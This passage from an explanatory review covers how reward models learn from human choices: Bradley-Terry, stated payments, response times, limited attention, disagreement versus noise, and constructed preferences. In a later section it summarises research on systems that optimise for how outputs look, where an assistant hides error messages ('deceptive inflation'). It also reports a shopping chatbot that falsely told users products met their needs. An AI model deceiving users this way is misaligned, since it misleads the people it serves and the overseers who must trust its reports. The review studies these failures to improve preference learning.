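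Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers compare pairs of chatbot answers and state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, some in dollars and others relative to a reference improvement worth 1. They divided each labeler's figures by the standard deviation of those figures to put them on a common scale. Labelers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per comparison. When several people judged the same small set of comparisons, they agreed about 67% of the time. The labelers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, and the researchers rely on earlier findings that stated and real payments are not very different.

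Labelers judged answers to three prompts, then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts, to test whether recording the strength of their preferences helped. A training method that used preference strength favoured the model the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only the order of preference. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%, which add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the labeler was indifferent.

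This is good evidence that stated amounts contain information about trade-offs that rankings lack, at least when the same person makes both judgments. Full training runs gave more mixed results. Both methods favoured the better answer in new pairs about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without). When the researchers weighted pairs by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% with amounts and 52.8% without. On differences of style, the method without amounts did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4, the scores were 5.9% with amounts and 3.8% without, so both models lost nearly every comparison.

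The researchers also present the distribution of amounts as evidence against Bradley-Terry, because it is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because Bradley-Terry makes an assumption about the errors in repeated judgments of one pair and does not restrict how gaps vary across pairs.

### Response times

A system could instead time the user's choice, which requires no extra question. The usual theory is the drift diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. If v is the utility gap and a is the distance to each barrier, which represents caution, then

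P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)), and average time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that approaches 1 as av grows. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that without the times, the model reduces to the logit model, which for two options is Bradley-Terry. The choices alone depend only on the product of a and v. A hasty user with a gap of 2 and a barrier of 0.5 therefore chooses A 88% of the time, and so does a cautious user with a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 2. But the cautious user takes 16 times as long. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this model to learn rewards from choices and times together.

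Response times also help measure the strength of a preference when the user almost always makes the same choice. With a barrier of 1, a user with a gap of 5 and a user with a gap of 10 both choose A more than 99.9% of the time, but the second user decides twice as fast.

Real response times depend on much besides strength of preference, including reading speed and the length of the answers. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Within each group, it trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for faster choices. In simulations with annotators of different speeds, it needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to perform equally well.

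Response times were a poor signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset of real choices between language model answers made by 227 crowdworkers. The workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which may have obscured any link between response time and strength. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better signal, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

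A system serving one user can't measure agreement among a panel. It can time the user's choices, and clicking a poster is a simpler task to time than one that requires a written justification. However, the simulations are not evidence that these times would indicate how strong a preference is. A slow click may mean that the user found the choice hard or was interrupted.

### Two fixed quality thresholds

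Fang and colleagues add judgments of single outputs. Each answer receives two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it clears a low quality threshold and one for a high threshold, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. They assume that an answer's utility varies from judgment to judgment around an average r, with standard deviation s. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal-distribution scores for the chances of clearing them, then

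s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a poster that clears the low one 84% of the time (z₁ = 1) and the high one 50% of the time (z₂ = 0) has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it cleared the low threshold 97.7% of the time (z₁ = 2) and the high one still 50%, its average would still be 1, but its standard deviation would be 0.5. With two thresholds, the system can therefore separate strength from noise. The thresholds also supply the missing constant, so the system can learn whether a poster is good as well as whether it is better than another.

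In the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. It scored slightly lower than Bradley-Terry on another benchmark, PPE-P, with 58.2% against 59.3%. When trained on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, it scored higher on both, with 83.8% against 79.4% on RewardBench and 61.4% against 60.9% on PPE-P. Using half of the threshold labels reduced accuracy on RewardBench only slightly.

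The thresholds may not account for all of these gains, because the labels also pass on some of a capable judge's knowledge about which answers are good. For a single user, the equivalent might be two buttons, "usable" and "ready to print". But the formulas require the chance of clearing each threshold, which a single button press doesn't provide. They also require fixed thresholds, and a user's standards may change.

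## Close calls and overlooked differences

Suppose the system shows the hiking club's user two new pairs of posters. The posters in one pair differ only in their shade of green. Those in the other look equally attractive, but poster B gives the wrong date in small print. A user who skips the small print may pick each poster about half the time in both pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means the two outputs are equally good for the user. That is roughly true of the two greens, but a poster with the wrong date is useless to the club. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* calls the choice between greens "hard because close" and the choice involving the date "hard because hidden".

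People do miss such differences when checking takes effort. In *Search Arena* (2025), users compared answers from language models that search the web and cite sources. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as citations that supported its claims (coefficients 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, did favour relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges penalised answers whose inline citations did not match the reference list, a fault they could see without opening a source. Whether people notice a difference therefore depends on who they are and how much work it takes to check.

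### Default, attention and true gap

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

log odds of picking A over B = η + β × Δ

Δ is the true gap, or how much better A is than B once the user has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much of that gap affects the choice. The default η is a tendency to pick A regardless of its merits, perhaps because it comes first or has a familiar format. The formula reduces to Bradley-Terry when η = 0 and β = 1, and the choice does not depend on Δ when β = 0.

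The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the effort of gathering information against the benefit of choosing better. In the theory, β is 1 divided by the effort information requires, so differences that are harder to check have less effect on choices. The theory suggests the formula but does not strictly imply it, and the paper uses it as an approximation.

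Very different situations can produce the same choices:

| Situation | Default | Attention | True gap | Log odds | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and the user looks carefully | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B has the wrong date in small print | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 55% |
| The user ignores the posters and slightly favours the left | 0.2 | 0 | Any | 0.2 | 55% |
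| A is worse but comes first | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.2 | 55% |

More clicks would only make the 55% estimate more precise. With any utilities and attention multipliers, the model fits the data perfectly if each pair's default equals the observed log odds minus attention times the utility gap. Even without defaults, any utilities that agree with the majority on every pair still fit if the attention on each pair equals the log odds divided by the gap.

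### How the second-best output can come first

A developer who fits Bradley-Terry anyway may get the ranking wrong, even if most people choose correctly on every pair. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Let ε be a small number, and let attention be ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C and 5ε for B against C. Perhaps C has an obvious flaw that shows up beside B but is harder to notice beside A. Multiplying each gap by its attention gives these log odds:

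- A over B: ε × 1 = ε
- A over C: ε/2 × 2 = ε
- B over C: 5ε × 1 = 5ε

No set of scores can match these numbers, because A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, or 6ε. When log odds are small and each pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry settles on approximately the least-squares compromise. Fixing C's score at 0 and writing a and b for the other two scores, it minimises

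(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B ranks first because its easy win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

The reversal also occurs at larger values of ε. At ε = 0.4, people pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, but the fitted model predicts they will pick B over A about 53% of the time.

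The result also depends on how often the system shows each pair. If it compared A with B three times as often as it compared either one with C, the same calculation would put A ahead by 2ε/7. Two products with identical users could therefore produce opposite rankings because they showed the pairs at different rates.

### The cycle test

Bradley-Terry log odds are differences between scores, so they must add up to zero around any loop of outputs. In the example, the log odds from A to B to C and back to A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that scores matching all the log odds exist if and only if the sum is zero around every loop.

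When the test fails, we can split the log odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that runs around the loops. In the example, the fitted scores account for −2ε/3 on A over B, 10ε/3 on B over C and −8ε/3 on C over A, leaving a cyclic part of 5ε/3 on each step. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds this split into a statistical model. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when the cyclic part dominates the rest. In the example it doesn't, so the majorities still rank A, B and C in the right order.

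Data that pass the test can still mislead. Suppose attention is the same on every pair, but people give each output a bonus for sounding confident. The loops then add up to zero and Bradley-Terry fits perfectly, but its scores include the bonus. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives reason to worry about this bonus. It varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones and that assertiveness distorted their judgments of errors.

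*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* applies the cycle test to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two language models. The full data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and keeping the largest connected group, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models remained. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds (p = 0.008). In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, where any cyclic part is due to chance, it averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of simulations.

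This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but weaker evidence about attention. The votes combine many people and many prompts, which can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention, and the platform chose which models to pair. The excess was largest for coding prompts (8.1% against 4.5% expected by chance), as the attention theory implies, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, where errors can also be hard to spot. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

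The misfit is also small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise. Hidden differences could still be common, though. If voters missed factual errors in every comparison, the errors would not affect the votes and the test could not detect them.

### More clicks or more attention

Low attention makes clicks expensive as evidence. Suppose a system knows that the true gap is either δ in A's favour or δ in B's favour, and also knows the attention and that there is no default. To be wrong at most a fraction α of the time, it needs at least

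n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

selections. With a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is about 4 selections if attention is 1, and about 325 if attention is 0.1. Tripling attention is therefore worth roughly nine times as many clicks. If attention is zero, no number of clicks is enough.

A system needs evidence besides the choices to separate attention from the gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gaps were known. The effect of a given gap on the log odds varied sixfold between participants, although this variation includes differences in eyesight and effort as well as attention. Nobody can set the true gap between two posters this way, but a system can sometimes observe where people look.

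De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred pairs of chatbot answers so readers had to reveal the words with a mouse. Three hundred people each judged ten pairs. They often decided before reaching the end of an answer, and skipped more words in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). They could easily miss an error in the last paragraph. People who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as people who disagreed, but this is little reassurance, since readers who all stop before the error will also agree.

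Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they each judged 60 pairs of images. The number of times a person's gaze switched between the two images distinguished high-confidence choices from the others with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. Counting these switches could help identify hesitant choices, but it is less likely to identify overlooked differences, because a user who never noticed the wrong date may feel confident.

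A system can also try to increase users' attention. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Working alone with a search engine, people were right 75.1% of the time. They then got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker on the sentences it was least sure about. Search results and quoted evidence helped without causing overreliance, whereas showing the fact-checker's verdict and confidence led people to follow it even when it was wrong. In the formula, evidence seems to increase β, while a verdict adds a new default. But as people became more practised, evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

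### When the user cannot see what matters

Extra attention doesn't help if the user can't see the important difference. A user choosing between thumbnails, for instance, can't tell which file will print blurred. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem theoretically in 2024, using examples such as a software assistant that hides an error message. They assume that people judge an output by its expected value, given what they can see and what they believe about the rest. Under that assumption, standard reward learning learns how good an output looks.

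They compare the behaviour that looks best with the behaviour that really is best, assuming that the same events always look the same to the person. If the two differ, a system that optimises for looks must do at least one of the following:

- It makes people overestimate its results more, which the researchers call deceptive inflation.
- It gives up real value so that people underestimate its results less, which they call overjustification. An assistant might fill the log with details that the user would rather not read, just to prove that an installation worked.

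Lang and colleagues show that knowing exactly what the person saw and believed lets a system correct for this only in some cases. In the driver example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. The system can therefore infer from people's choices only an average of the values they put on those two outcomes, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Even with unlimited choices, it could not rule out that a person greatly values having error messages switched off. In the example of the overlong log, by contrast, the choices determine the person's utilities up to the usual constant.

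The researchers tested four versions of these examples with a simulated person. The standard method failed to find the best behaviour in all four, while a method that allowed for the person's limited view found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the choices did not settle which behaviour was best.

### Position and other defaults

Search engines provide the classic evidence on position. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they answered ten questions using Google, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether they
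 clicked it because it was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Even when independent judges rated the lower result as more relevant, students clicked only the upper one on 10 results pages and only the lower one on 7. When the judges favoured the upper result, the counts were 15 and 1.

The quality of the other results also affected which ones students clicked. When the researchers reversed Google's whole ranking, students clicked on results that were less relevant on average. A click was therefore poor evidence that a result was good in absolute terms.

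Clicks were more useful as comparisons between results. If a student skipped the second result and clicked the third, the researchers inferred that the third was more relevant. Such inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges. The method works because it uses only clicks that go against the default of choosing the higher-ranked result.

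The attention model shows this effect. Suppose the first poster has a default of 1, attention is 1, and each poster is equally likely to be better by a gap of 1. A click on the first poster raises the probability that it is better from 50% to only 64%, while a click on the second raises the probability that it is better from 50% to 81%.

Position seems to matter less when people compare two generated answers side by side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second answer, though stronger models may have written more of those answers. De Langis and colleagues found no significant effect. A designer can remove a position effect by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log odds. If A's log odds of being chosen are βΔ + η when it comes first and βΔ − η when it comes second, their average is βΔ. Averaging still doesn't separate attention from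 the gap, or remove the effect of defaults that belong to the output itself, such as a confident tone.

### Is choice on reflection the right target?

All of this treats the choice a fully attentive person would make as the correct one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* defines the true gap by the evaluation that "the principal" wants the person to apply after processing all the relevant information. Someone picking their own poster is both the principal and the user. But a company training a chat assistant might want its raters to apply criteria that the raters don't share, and it could then mistake their disagreement for inattention.

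The case for an informed standard is strongest when the user lacks a fact. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people shopped with the help of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. The chatbot sometimes falsely told them that a product met their requirements. Users rated it 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64%. For a chatbot trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account, the ratings were 3.69 and 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%. The researchers had assigned the requirements, such as an 8K screen, so there was little room to dispute what counted as a good purchase.

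The standard is harder to defend when reflection changes how people weigh facts they already have. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences keep changing, so whether they endorse a result depends on when we ask them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that people often form preferences in new situations by reflecting, so a different prompt for reflection might produce a different preference.

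People's considered accounts of what they want can also be less accurate than their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with writing, yet urgency had almost no correlation with when they chose help. The effort a message required had a correlation of 0.60 with those choices.

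It seems reasonable for a system to correct for a date the user overlooked, but not for a quick reaction to a watercolour. The system can point out the date and let the user choose again, without predicting what they would want on reflection.

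## Disagreement, noise and forced answers

Suppose the hiking club shows posters A and B to 100 members, makes each of them pick one, and keeps no record of who picked what. Fifty pick A and fifty pick B. Three very different clubs could produce this result:

- In a noisy club, every member forms a preference when asked, but it is as likely to be for A as for B and could change the next time.
- In a divided club, half the members firmly want A and the other half firmly want B.
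- In an indifferent club, nobody prefers either poster, and members clicked only because the form required an answer.

The noisy club can average the votes, conclude that neither poster is ahead and print either one. The divided club should personalise, perhaps by printing both. The indifferent club should ask again with different posters or a different question, because the votes contain no information about what its members want.

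### What anonymous clicks can establish

No analysis of the votes can tell these clubs apart, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* In their model, a person's true answer to a question can be A, B or neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and pairs the person can't compare. A person's lean is their chance of answering A minus their chance of answering B, so it is 1 for someone who always wants A and −1 for someone who always wants B. Three quantities then describe the group:

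- The average direction, μ, is the average lean.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the leans across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, however erratically they answer, and 1 in the divided club.
- The non-binary share, α, is how often people's true answer is "neither".

The model assumes that a forced choice turns every "neither" into the toss of a fair coin. These tosses add equally to both sides, so the chance of a click on A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, which means that unlimited votes would fix the average direction and nothing else. Any values of the other two fit the votes equally well, provided that

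α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The same clear majority can come from very different preferences. If 70% of members pick A, μ is 0.4. Every member might pick A 70% of the time (τ = 0, α = 0). Alternatively, 70% might always want A and 30% always want B (τ = 0.84, α = 0), or 40% might firmly want A while the other 60% don't care (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6). Printing A would disappoint 30% of members in the second case and nobody in the third.

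A better statistical model would not help. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data encode only the probability that people prefer one output to another in a given context. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the scores that best reproduce those probabilities. For each of the three clubs, it would give the two posters equal scores, which match the probabilities exactly.

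### Asking the same person twice

One remedy is to show some members the same pair again and record that both clicks came from one person. Clicks from two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Two clicks from the same person disagree with probability (1 − ν)/2, where ν is the average of the squared leans. Since the variance τ equals ν − μ²,

(disagreement between people) − (disagreement within a person) = τ/2

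The other remedy is to let people abstain, which directly measures the share of people whose preferences are not binary. The table shows the results each addition would give in the three clubs.

| Club | Two members disagree | One member's two answers disagree | Persistent disagreement | Abstentions | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | Average the answers |
| Divided | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% | Personalise |
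| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% | Ask again |

Repeated questions identify only the divided club, and abstention identifies only the indifferent one. A system needs both to tell the divided, indifferent and noisy clubs apart.

People can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point. Agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity ratings.

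The formula also depends on Saravanan and colleagues' assumption that each person has a stable type and that, given this type, their two answers are independent. This assumption may often fail. If the members of the indifferent club remember their first click and repeat it to appear consistent, disagreement within a person falls from 50% to 0%, and the club looks exactly like the divided one. A longer delay between answers makes this less likely, because people can forget their choices, but it also gives their preferences time to change. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that retests take time and money and can make annotators careless or lead them to lower their standards when tired.

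Even real, persistent disagreement may not come from different preferences. A member who always clicks the left poster looks consistent unless the positions are swapped the second time. People may also understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators judging which answer is more "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem. A clearer question would fix this, and personalising would be a mistake.

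### Letting people abstain

An abstain option becomes more important if people with no preference choose one option more often than the other when forced to answer. Suppose 60% of the club has no preference, and these members click the first poster, A, three times out of four. Another 25% want B and 15% want A. Poster A then receives 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 60% of the votes, although more members want B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when the bias in forced answers is unknown, anonymous votes don't even establish the direction of the average preference. If members could abstain, the club would see that 15% want A, 25% want B and 60% have no preference.

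Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the answers dramatically. The effect may be smaller for comparisons of generated outputs, because these are often more concrete than survey questions about politics.

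The share of forced choices that hide a tie is unlikely to be negligible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers to questions they had asked in the past, and 18% of their 821 judgments were "about the same". In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could call the answers equal in quality. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter or so, one group saw a difference and the other saw a tie. If the annotators had been forced to choose and had broken those ties at random, about half of these cases would have looked like outright conflict.

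A single abstain button still combines different answers. Someone who finds two posters equally good will be happy with either, but someone who can't compare them, perhaps because one has the better picture and the other the clearer text, may need to know where the poster will hang before choosing. Saravanan and colleagues show that such a button reveals only the total of the two groups. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", like those that Christiano and colleagues offered in 2017, would distinguish them. Some people may also abstain to save effort, which would inflate the non-binary share.

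### Choosing a response

Saravanan and colleagues turn their three quantities into a rule. If the non-binary share exceeds a threshold, the system asks again. If it doesn't, but persistent disagreement exceeds its own threshold, the system personalises. Otherwise it averages the answers. The rule checks the non-binary share first because a system should not average answers that people may not have meant, or use them to personalise.

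Tests of the rule used only synthetic data, with 512 anonymous votes per question and up to 64 extra answers of each kind. With the votes alone, the rule did little better than chance at choosing among the three responses. It chose reliably only when it had both repeats and abstentions. The simulated people followed the model's assumptions, so these results confirm the mathematics but do not show that real people answer this way.

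The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. If both quantities are at least 0.2 from their thresholds, the bound ensures the right response for a single question 95% of the time with about 240 answers that allow abstention, 3,830 repeated pairs and 15,320 anonymous votes. The simulation suggests that fewer may be enough in practice. Even so, the approach looks more useful to a company that can study a sample of its questions closely than to a club with 100 members.

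How inconsistent annotators are handled can change the result considerably. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them makes sense if they were answering at random, but it discards real opinions if their judgments depended on details that varied between the questions.

### Hidden differences between annotators

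Work on hidden differences in reward learning goes back to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. This could be the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, the day or ordinary noise.

In one published example, a college admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and including the information lowers utility by 1 for each of them but raises it by 10 for each of the others. Including it would raise average utility by 1.2, yet 80% of the choices favor leaving it out. A developer who treats the other 20%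 as noise will discard the choices of the users with the most at stake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count, and that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context. Standard reward learning does recover that ranking if hidden context affects every output's utility in the same random way, as simple noise might.

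Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each output instead of a single number. They tried this on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but they did not give the model the criterion used for each pair. The answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in utility when the model was trained only on helpfulness judgments, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness judgments. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that the model lacked information that affected the judgments.

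This does not contradict the theorem about anonymous votes, because the method pools many different pairs and assumes that utilities follow a normal distribution. The theorem concerns a single pair and makes no such assumption. The method also counts ordinary noise as hidden context, so a developer can use it to detect that people's choices conflict, but not to tell whether the cause is noise or disagreement.

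Another remedy is to offer three options. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the users want the exact opposite of the other half. Every pair then splits 50-50, just as it would if everyone picked at random. Suppose the club instead offers a bright, a medium and a muted poster. If half the members strongly like bright colours and half strongly dislike them, the medium poster gets few votes, perhaps 5%. If everyone picks at random, it gets a third.

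Asking each person to pick once from three outputs can reveal the mix of tastes in a group, without identifying anyone or asking anyone twice. The proof requires more assumptions than the one for repeated questions, including that people choose according to Luce's formula and that utility is a weighted sum of known features. These picks still can't distinguish a group that chooses noisily from one that is indifferent, since both would spread their votes evenly.

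Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each made a single choice and had one of three personalities, two of them opposites and the third unrelated. Models trained on choices from sets of three predicted the choices of each opposite personality with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% for models trained on pairs. For the third personality, the models trained on sets of three were slightly less accurate (63.4% against 65.1%). MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* describes a related proof that rankings of three items can reveal correlations between preferences, such as whether fans of independent films also like foreign ones, while comparisons of two can't.

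Users may differ in ways that a system can't predict. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of individual taste did not reliably improve accuracy on two real datasets, although their method did recover differences they had deliberately added to data.

### One user who gives different answers

A single user can produce the same even split. Suppose that over a year the club's secretary picks watercolours over photographs half the time. The secretary may be choosing at random, may not care, or may want watercolours for posters and photographs for safety notices. In the last case, a saved note that they have no preference would be wrong every time. These causes can also combine, as in MIT News's example of someone who normally picks coffee in the morning and tea after dinner but occasionally does the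 reverse.

The test for persistent disagreement also works with tasks in place of people. In the secretary's case, choices from two randomly selected tasks disagree half the time, while choices within one kind of task always agree. The gap of 50 percentage points means the disagreement comes entirely from the task, so the system should keep a separate preference for each kind of task.

This test requires the system to know which tasks belong together. In *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, Liang (2016) proposes a method for telling whether inconsistent choices come from errors or from several preferences. Liang looks for an explanation that uses few preferences and leaves few choices unexplained. The number of preferences has to be limited because a separate preference for every choice would explain any record perfectly. Liang shows that this method can recover the correct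 number of preferences when errors are rare.

A person's preferences can also vary within one task, depending on which considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. They object to treating these choices like answers from someone with no preference, or answers that change with the wording or order of the options.

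*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives some idea of how much one person's answers vary. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", although with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The participants judged answers to their own questions, so their choices couldn't be compared with anyone else's.

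Repeated questions are also awkward for someone who just wants a poster. If the system asks again immediately, the user remembers the first answer. Waiting three days makes that less likely, but the user may have already printed the poster by then. A "no preference" button is more practical because it works the first time the user sees the pair.

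## Whether a settled preference exists before the choice

Offering a "no preference" button means assuming that users know whether they have a preference. Someone who has never thought about what a hiking poster should look like may come to favour a watercolour over a photograph only while comparing the two.

Reward learning usually assumes that the user has a preference before choosing and that the click indicates it, with some error. If so, more clicks bring the estimate closer to that preference. Another view is that the user forms the preference partly while answering, so it depends in part on the wording of the question, the options and the act of choosing. In that case, additional clicks partly measure the effect of the questions.

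### Constructed preferences

Much of the evidence for the second view comes from experiments in which people give opposite answers when the same question is asked in two ways. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. People chose between a safer bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, and a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

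People with settled preferences would not reverse them this way. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing leads people to look for a good reason, such as better odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and, to their surprise, reproduced it. Later researchers eliminated the reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can apparently learn to be consistent, but those choosing a poster have not had that training.

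The conflict also appears without gambling. In another experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would make that choice. An image generator that collects both clicks and star ratings could have the same problem if users click the poster that is better on the most important attribute but give the other one more stars.

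Slovic applies this account to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. It is less plausible for a user who has always hated orange.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in 3 of the 15 trials used a card trick to swap in the rejected one. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues extended the work to the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

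A swap can also change what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose from the same pairs of faces again later in the session. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6% when there had been one, and 43.8% when there had been one they did not notice. The 56.6% figure is better evidence than the 43.8% figure because the experimenters assigned swaps at random, while people may fail to notice swaps mainly when they have little preference to begin with.

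In a second experiment, people who were openly given the face they had rejected and looked at it for ten seconds still chose consistently 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap. Believing they had chosen a face therefore seems to have made people like it more. An interface that wrongly tells a user "you prefer watercolours" might have a similar effect.

### Aligning to Illusions

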